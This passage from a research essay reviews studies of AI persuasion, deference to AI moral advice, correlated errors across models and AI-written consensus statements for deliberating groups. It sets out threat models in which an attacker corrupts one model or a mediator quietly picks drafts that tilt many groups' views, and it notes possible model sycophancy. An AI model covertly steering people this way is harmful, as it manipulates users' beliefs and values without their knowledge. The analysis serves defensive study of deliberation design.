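On the hopeful reading of the correlation, the models gave people the kind of information that poll participants receive, and informed people tend to move that way. The researchers lean towards this reading. The correlation held within each political party, and talking about travel did not produce it, which supports their view.

The models and the polls may instead push people in the same direction for a reason unrelated to sound reflection. The experts who shape briefing booklets may share assumptions with the people who wrote the models' training text, and some of that text may have described these polls. A shared slant would then produce the correlation. If so, organisers who gave the hundred groups advisers from six companies might have changed the style of the advice more than its influence.

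*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes the similarity between models as encouraging. It is encouraging if the influence is good, but if the influence is bad, it removes a possible defence. The data cannot settle which reading is right.

The increased spread offers some hope of diversity, because a push that moved everyone equally would have left it unchanged. Suppose the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 3.1 points and people's changes were unrelated to their starting views. The individual changes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so some people would have moved much further than others, or in the opposite direction. But Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic. If so, opinions spread out because each person heard their own view repeated, which would make people harder to attack with one argument but would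 not improve their judgment.

Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. A model could also move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The researchers therefore recommend separate tests of whether models lead people to true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly. To use the polls as a standard, they also have to assume that another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in a similar way. All the participants were American, and the idea that deliberation makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy.

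A common attack could get past this standard even if the polls were perfect. An attacker who corrupted a model's advice on only one of the 65 proposals might hardly change the overall correlation. Organisers would also need to hold a deliberative poll on digital minds before they could test advice about them, and the attacker could try to slant the poll's booklet.

### Following moral advice without reasons

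The policy experiments suggest that people respond to facts and arguments, but with moral advice they may respond mainly to the recommendation. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. An AI model wrote all of the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. Participants considered the philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but this made no significant difference to how far the advice moved them.

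A second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's past performance mattered. Some participants first put questions to an AI system that researchers had instructed to give useless advice. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this system far below one that gave sensible answers, yet its later advice about the dilemma swayed them about as much as the sensible system's did.

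In the third experiment, which had 663 participants, some people received selfish advice with good reasons, some received the same advice followed only by a restatement of the dilemma, and some received it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The absurd reasons backfired, making people about 7 points more generous. The advice without reasons made people about 7 points more selfish. The averages imply that advice with good reasons made them roughly 10 points more selfish, so good reasons may have helped somewhat, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

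Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and then defer to it. If that is right, differences in which arguments people find convincing will not protect them much, because a persuader only needs to make a recommendation that isn't obvious nonsense. Deferring is also closer to value corruption than being persuaded by reasons. Someone who learned that they had changed their mind on a machine's recommendation might well reject that process, even if they liked the result.

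These findings are compatible with facts having been important in the policy experiments. People often know little about a policy, so an AI system can tell them something new, but they already know why promises matter and why an extra $100 is useful. The moral standing of digital minds involves both technical facts that few people know and moral judgements on which people might simply defer.

### Minutes of persuasion and a year of reflection

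In nearly all of these experiments, one person talked with one persuader for six to fourteen minutes, usually about a policy or a candidate. Kalla's experiment, in which a chatbot argued quietly and had very little effect, lasted eight weeks but was also about policy. None of the researchers then had the participants talk with one another. In a group discussion, a sceptical member might have exposed the fault in a persuader's argument, or a group whose members had all heard it might have polarized further.

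It is also unclear how far the results apply to deep values. People might defend a conviction about the sanctity of life much more firmly than an opinion on corporate tax. But few people have a settled conviction about digital minds, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was greatest among people who knew least about the issue.

The longest follow-up suggests that the effect of a single conversation usually wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the participants' conversations about a policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. If they would, a persuader would do better to start early and work through the AI advisers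 that the groups consult all year. Otherwise, the persuader could wait until shortly before the groups report their conclusions.

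## How alike AI advisers are, and whether users take on their errors

The hundred groups could avoid depending on one company's model by choosing advisers from several companies. But competing models may still make the same mistakes, so asking three of them may be little better than asking one. Shared mistakes mislead the groups only if people adopt them, and researchers have much better evidence on whether models share mistakes than on whether people adopt them.

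### Models that miss the same questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error was the probability it gave to yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the probability of yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

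Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research rather than from people who answered these questions. This probably overstates the difference, because the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each independently gives probabilities that vary at random around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcomes. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect, which would also have raised the correlation between human forecasters answering the same questions.

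*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the audit mentioned earlier, handles this problem better. It had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 per cent, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

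Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. This may be somewhat too high, because the estimate draws ten labels at random from everyone who labelled an item and so cannot show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them slightly more alike, reducing their effective number of independent votes to 1.9.

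When two language models both get a question wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another test, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement could occur in any population, because people would also tend to choose the more tempting wrong options.

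The more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. This suggests that progress makes models more alike, but mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, and two models err independently. If each picks the true answer 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, they will agree on about 43 per cent of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each picks the true answer 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on about 78 per cent, mostly because they are both right and the key is wrong. Questions about values have no answer key, so a group whose advisers agree cannot easily tell whether the advisers are right or are making the same mistake.

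All of these models are now old. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested somewhat newer ones on 113 forecasting questions and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so even using models from different countries may not add much variety. Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the others.

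They then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one. The best combination took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They measured accuracy on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because one could largely replace the other. The researchers work for a forecasting company and give no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

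### Answers to open-ended questions

People who reflect on their values are more likely to ask an adviser an open-ended question, such as what matters about an issue, than to choose from four options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, on a measure of similarity in meaning that gives 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated texts. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

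In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and still found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison implied.

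Even the critics found a river in 80 per cent of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90 per cent of those they re-examined from the original project. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Nobody knows whether people would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them.

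They also found that users can get more varied answers by asking for them. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A group that asks its adviser for unusual considerations about digital minds might therefore hear the most common one less often without hearing many new ones.

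### Agreement on moral questions

*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), is the most direct comparison of models and people on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each judged 500 short cases, deciding, for example, whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable. Three people from a pool of five also judged each case. On average, pairs of models agreed on 91 per cent of cases and pairs of people on 88 per cent.

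The models differed more clearly from people in the reasons they gave. When they judged an everyday action wrong, models and people chose from ten principles, including harm, honesty, justice and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose, divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. On excuses for not doing one's duty, the figures were 0.48 and 0.27. Three groups with advisers from three companies would therefore tend to hear the same reasons as well as the same verdicts, so any one of them would be less likely to hear an objection the others had missed.

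Five people are a very small sample of humanity. The cases were chosen to be short and clear, so most judges would agree on them anyway, and none was as unfamiliar as the moral standing of digital minds. The reasons a model states may also differ from what produced its verdict.

Other research has found differences between companies' models. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models from six companies on 27 moral dilemmas and reports distinct ethical patterns across the companies. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports systematic differences between companies in how much weight their models give to values such as loyalty. Yet compared with a representative sample of Americans, most of the models it tested gave more weight to the values that liberals emphasise and less to those that conservatives emphasise. Within each company, the more capable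 models differed more from the public.

Models can therefore differ from one another and still lean the same way. Groups that consult several companies' models may hear real disagreement, but averaging the answers would not remove the shared lean, as in the earlier example of a common shift. A departure from public opinion is not necessarily an error, though. The public may be wrong about digital minds, and the models' answers may reflect something most people have missed.

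### Why separate companies' models resemble one another

Spiro suggests three causes of the similarity between models. Companies train their models on much of the same public internet text, so the models learn the same assumptions and miss the same arguments. Companies also train them to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters at different companies may reward similar habits. Nearly all the models also use the same basic design, the transformer. Jiang and colleagues add that a company may train its model on text that other companies' models wrote, either deliberately or because so much of it is now online. One model's mistake could then pass to other companies' models.

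Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. Some evidence for the first cause is that the models' forecasting biases resembled those of people who made forecasts before ChatGPT existed. Forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of yes on technology questions by 25 percentage points, as did the three models. Across five subjects, the correlation between the human and model biases was 0.87. That is too few subjects to rule out chance, but if the resemblance is real, the models may have learned these biases from human writing.

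A group whose members share a blind spot would get little help from such a model. They might consult it to check their reasoning and mistake its agreement for independent confirmation, when they and the model had learned the same assumption from the same books and newspapers.

### Whether people absorb the models' errors

Spiro also looked for the models' errors in human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the end of October and the following February, the forecasters' combined predictions moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for the movement towards the actual outcomes, each 10-point gap between the models' forecast and the forecasters' earlier one was associated with a movement of only 0.2 points towards the models. This was not statistically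 significant, and plausible values ranged from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined predictions were much more accurate than the best model's, so they had little reason to defer to AI. The test also used models that did not exist in early 2023, so it measured movement towards advice that nobody could yet have received.

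Experiments can avoid this problem by deciding who gets help from an AI system. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The later experiment described above found the same effect on political issues, including the death penalty and fracking, and warnings did not prevent it.

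AI help can also make people's ideas more alike without favouring a conclusion. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. Ideas from people who had used it were usually less varied as a set. Several ChatGPT users who had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan named it Build-a-Breeze Castle. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that stories written with AI-generated ideas were individually more creative but more similar to one another.

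Zhivar Sourati and colleagues argue in a review of this field that AI systems reinforce dominant ways of writing and reasoning at the expense of others. If they are right, a hundred groups could each like the ideas their AI adviser gave them and still have fewer different ideas in total than a hundred groups without one. But the brainstorming and story experiments measured the variety of what people produced, not whether their beliefs became less accurate. A smaller set of ideas makes it more likely that all the groups will miss the same objection, but that doesn't show that they have adopted a model's mistake.

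### Consulting a panel of advisers

Someone who doubts one AI adviser can ask several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the effect of doing so with 348 people in two studies. In the first, participants made 50 predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers before giving a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on 70 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions.

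Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, participants' accuracy rose from about 71 per cent with one adviser to 74 per cent with three. Five advisers helped no more than three did.

Participants followed three advisers more readily when all three agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. On the income task, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90 per cent of the time when all three advisers supported it, but 46 per cent of the time when one dissented. People who started with the right answer kept it 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60 per cent of the time when one of the three agreed with them. The other two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again, showed the same pattern. With five advisers split three to two, the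 advice no longer improved accuracy significantly.

The researchers did not randomise which questions produced agreement, so the unanimous questions may have differed in other ways. The result is still worrying, because Kohli found that real models tend to make the same errors. His nine judges were unanimous on about a third of the sentence pairs, and 9 per cent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. People who consult several companies' models may therefore give up a correct answer because the models agree, even though that agreement deserves much less trust than it seems to.

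Agreement among AI advisers may affect people differently on moral questions. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an experiment on social issues in which people did not treat agreement among several AI systems as a sign of reliability. They suggest that people care more about fitting in when a question has no right answer. That would still be a problem for the groups, because wanting to fit in with three advisers could change someone's values without giving them a reason to change.

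### A loop between users and models

Users' opinions also influence the models, because companies train new models on what people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose that this creates a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. They argue that this could reduce the diversity of opinion and make false beliefs permanent.

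Suppose, for example, that each of the hundred groups starts with one independent piece of evidence about digital minds. A model trained on their writing learns their average view and reports it back. The first report is very useful because it gives every group the benefit of all hundred pieces of evidence. The groups adopt the average and write about it, and the next model learns the same view from them. If the groups treat its answer as new evidence, they become as confident as if they had two hundred pieces.

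After ten rounds, the groups are as confident as if they had a thousand pieces of evidence, although they still have only the hundred they had after the first round. Suppose someone then makes a discovery worth another hundred pieces. It should count for half of the groups' new view, but they give it only one eleventh of the weight. An error in the original average would therefore survive evidence that should have corrected it. The groups would be making the mistake that Enke and Zimmermann studied, counting overlapping reports as separate ones, but here the overlap would be hidden in a model's training.

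Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in simulations and in records of real conversations with GPT models. In the real conversations, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or changed what people used them for. Nobody has yet followed a false moral belief through several generations of models and users.

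### What a choice of company buys

In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between two models from the same company and about 0.39 between two from different companies. A pair from one company is thus worth 1.39 independent votes, and a pair from two companies 1.44. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest. The gap between 1.39 and 1.44 is uncertain because only two companies had more than one model on the panel. But it would have to be far larger for switching companies to be an effective way to avoid shared errors.

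Kim and colleagues found a larger effect on one of their two tests. On that test, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points, and models with the same basic design did so by about 8. On the other test, coming from the same company added only 2 points. The forecasting results suggest that a model's training matters more than which company sells it, since special training made an open model one of the two most useful members of the team. The earlier experiment on policy conversations also found that models from six companies shifted people's opinions in much the same way.

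Using models from several companies helps more against an attacker who tampers with a single model. Suppose the groups are split equally among the companies, and an attacker corrupts one company's model so that every group using it gives the wrong answer. By the earlier formula for the share of a crowd that an attack can move, three companies are enough only if the unaffected groups are right more than 75 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, the organisers need more than six. Errors that all the models share would lower every group's accuracy and raise the number of companies needed.

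This calculation also assumes that different brands are different models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If the models had a common origin, an attacker who corrupted that origin could have reached the customers of both companies.

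## How AI-written consensus statements are made, and what trials found

An AI adviser talks with one person at a time, so the members of a group can still compare what they heard and write their own conclusion. An AI mediator does more of the group's work, because it drafts the text that the group accepts or rejects.

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe training it to write statements that the members of a group would endorse. Each member communicates privately with the machine and never with the other members, much as two sides in a dispute may each meet a mediator alone.

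### From five opinions to one statement

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion with reasons, usually a short paragraph. A language model uses all the opinions to draft candidate statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and puts forward the candidates that do best.

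The members then rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The language model drafts new candidates using the critiques, the second model predicts the rankings again, and the members vote again. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

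The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose five people discuss whether the law should protect digital minds, and the language model drafts three statements. Statement A calls for protection now. B calls for research first, and for protection if the minds turn out to be able to suffer. C opposes protection. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
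|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Omar | A | B | C |
| Ines | B | C | A |
| Karl | C | B | A |
| Joan | C | B | A |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each, and B would come last. But Ines, Karl and Joan prefer B to A, while Ruth, Omar and Ines prefer B to C. B wins both of its contests by three votes to two, so the machine chooses it.

Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no candidate beats all the others. With three candidates, the Schulze method then disregards the narrowest win. The method also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. If the language model had drafted two versions of A, A's supporters might have divided their first choices between them, and C could have won a count of first choices. Under the Schulze method, B would still have beaten every other statement by three votes to two.

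B is the first choice of only one member in five, and it wins because nobody strongly objects to it. The result also depends on the second model's predictions. If the model had wrongly predicted that Ines preferred C to B, C would have won both of its contests. The members could have corrected that mistake in their own vote only if B was still among the statements they saw.

### What the trials found

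The trials involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They used an old language model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, so they are a poor guide to how well current models would write such statements.

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups to compare the machine with human mediators. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, and received some training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

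A group of 155 people who had not taken part judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of statement in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and had taken them some effort. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine sometimes did not receive them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their critiques.

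Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Average agreement rose by about eight points. One member joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one member doing this in every fifth group. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

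Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Because these people did not talk to one another, this does not show that the machine works better than discussion. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that private mediation itself brings people together and that the machine may not be essential.

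The movement somewhat favoured majorities, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, while minorities grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers also used a measure of meaning to place each text between agreement and disagreement. By this measure, minorities, who made up 29 per cent of members on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough, because a text's position accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of their own positions.

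Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a group of 200 people that matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. In three weekly online sessions in 2023, the machine's statements received similarly high endorsement, and agreement again rose. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, these sessions had no experts or fact-finding. Separate groups also shifted their views in the same direction on some questions, which could have more than one cause.

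### What the designers now claim and concede

In January 2026, several of the same researchers reassessed the machine in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the strong endorsement mainly to the simulated election. They argue that the voting rule makes clear how the machine weighs people's views and would let organisers give minorities more weight.

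They mainly hope to include far more people. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. However, one system would write all 111 statements, so the tables would share a channel. A view held by three people at every table could also disappear, because all 100 statements entering the second round would lean towards the views of the other seven.

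Tessler and colleagues concede several weaknesses. The original machine avoided exact repeats among its candidate statements but did nothing else to vary them. The second model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing themselves, and so miscount their votes. In a large group, aiming for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether a summary of a thousand opinions included some that the machine had invented. The machine also relies on people to be sincere, but some might learn to manipulate the result by misstating their opinions. It is still unknown whether people would take part in good faith when real political decisions were at stake.

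AI facilitation may discourage some people from taking part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the groups may lose the members who are hardest for an AI system to sway.

### Questions before a discussion

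An AI system could instead help people prepare and then leave them to talk to one another. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*). Each group held a text discussion of one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them work out what they thought, what they knew versus assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others reflected on the same questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

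Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher on an index of quality, which measures, among other things, whether people justify their claims and respect counterarguments. About 62 per cent of these groups scored above the median control group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of talk the chatbot encouraged. However, the researchers checked them against another model's scores and against human judgements of 108 messages.

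The chatbot had more effect on when people changed their views than on the views they ended up with. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of those who had used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount, and the direction of change did not differ between conditions. On average, support for facial recognition and for work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had fallen by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

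Opinions within groups converged in every condition. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 in the control group. Li and colleagues showed that each reduction was significant, but this does not establish that the reductions differ from one another.

This is encouraging for the hundred groups, because it suggests that an AI system can ask people searching questions without pushing them towards one side. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, and whoever runs such a chatbot could change that instruction. All the participants had also read the same short introduction to their policy, which may partly explain why opinions moved the same way with and without the chatbot.

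### Keeping several views in the result

Two other designs do not produce a single statement for the group. On Polis, an online platform that Small and colleagues described in 2021, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Software clusters people who vote alike and shows where the clusters agree and differ. For the five people in the example, Polis might show a cluster around A, another around C, and Ines between them. Tessler and colleagues object that votes on separate statements leave out much of people's reasoning.

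Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a set of statements guaranteed to represent people proportionally. Roughly, if five statements are to represent a hundred people, any twenty who share a view are entitled to one of them. If the hundred divided in the same proportions as the five people above, A's supporters would be entitled to two statements, C's to two and B's to one. The guarantee depends on how well the language model can write suitable statements and predict who would support them.

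If the organisers want to examine dissent, either design would suit the hundred groups better than a single statement. An objection that only one group in ten has found could be left out of a compromise but still appear in a cluster or statement of its own.

### Representatives that deliberate for people

All these methods require people to take part themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives take part for them. Each representative interviews its user and keeps notes. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. There it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. When someone adds a new proposal, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking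 until the representatives revise their rankings.

By May 2026, the site had 159 representatives, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The opinions in a deliberation were more alike when representatives wrote from their notes (0.745 on a measure of similarity in meaning) than when they first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

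Low and colleagues suggest that the language model's view of a topic may be replacing the user's. Opinions from representatives that users ran on other systems were just as similar to one another, though those systems presumably used a wider range of models. If Low and colleagues are right, a deliberation with 54 participants could contain far fewer than 54 separate judgements even before anyone tried to influence it.

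Users could have corrected their representatives, since the site lets them edit everything and emails them each week about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose representatives ran on the site itself had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have checked what their representatives had done.

The researchers also compared ten ways of turning the opinions from ten deliberations into one statement, using two AI models as judges. The site's own method scored highest for representing its participants, but its statements were vague. Asking one language model to write something specific gave the most practical statements. The judges' verdicts differed on whether these represented people. One judge picked them over a plain summary in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87 per cent.

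### Whether consensus is the right goal

Some critics think AI that generates consensus has the wrong aim, even if it works well. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement such a system would produce. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, and never wanted deliberation to be a procedure for reaching it. A system that searches for the text most likely to win approval may therefore conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly objects to giving humans a secondary role.

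The designers' 2026 assessment does not name Volpe, but it contains a reply. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine searches for common ground, which in linguistics means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members could endorse it as a fair account of their dispute. The designers see such statements as material for further discussion and do not intend them to be binding.

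This reply shows that a mediator need not hide disagreement, but the machine in the trials had a narrower task. Its designers had trained it to win endorsement, and it wrote statements of what "we" believe. In 67 per cent of the survey responses after each round, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Yet in 60 per cent, they said their view had not changed. At least a quarter of the responses must therefore have included both answers. The machine may have expressed these people's views better than they had, or their views may have shifted without their noticing.

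Endorsement is also hard to interpret. If ninety of the hundred groups endorsed a compromise like statement B, the organisers would not know how many people favoured protecting digital minds, or whether members believed the statement or only found it fair. To find out, they would also need each member's private opinion.

Zaghouani proposes that every group statement include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and that members be able to trace each clause to the opinions behind it. To test whether one person's opinion had shaped a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without that opinion and compare the two versions. Nobody has yet tried this proposal with real groups. The test could mislead if several members had picked up the same argument from their AI advisers, because removing any one of their opinions might leave the clause unchanged.

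## Whether one statement writer could steer many groups

Even if members could trace every clause of a statement to their own opinions, the mediator would still have chosen one of several texts they would have accepted. In the earlier example, five people settled on statement B, which called for research first and protection for digital minds if they turn out to be able to suffer. Suppose the mediator had instead written that the law should protect digital minds unless research shows they cannot suffer. Ruth and Omar, who favour protection, would like this version slightly better, and Karl and Joan would like it slightly less. Ines might not notice the difference, and either version could beat the two extreme statements by three votes to two. But if the research is inconclusive, only the second version protects digital minds.

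The members could decide this point themselves if they saw both versions, but the mediator decides it for them if it drafts or presents only one. Tessler and colleagues had the Habermas Machine draft sixteen candidate statements at a time and choose among them by a simulated vote. The vote protects members on points they care about, because drafts that don't reflect their preferences tend to lose. It offers little protection on points they haven't considered, and a question about digital minds would raise many of these.

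Suppose, for illustration, that four of the sixteen drafts would be about equally popular, and that their effects on readers' support for protection have a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Someone who always picked the draft most favourable to protection would raise support by about 0.1 points on average, and all four drafts could still be honest summaries. This is the attack that Christiano thought a defender could not identify from any single message.

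The tilt can carry over into the second round, because the machine bases its new drafts on the winning statement and the members' critiques as well as their original opinions. People who read that the law should protect digital minds unless research rules out suffering will mostly criticise that sentence, for instance by asking how much research would be enough. The machine will address those critiques in its new drafts, and may never return to the question of which side should have to prove its case.

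A tilt can also arise by accident. Tessler and colleagues report that people over 65 were underrepresented in the sample used to train the machine. If the machine therefore predicts older members' rankings from younger people's preferences, its mistakes could favour the same kind of statement in every group with older members.

### A tilt that no group can see

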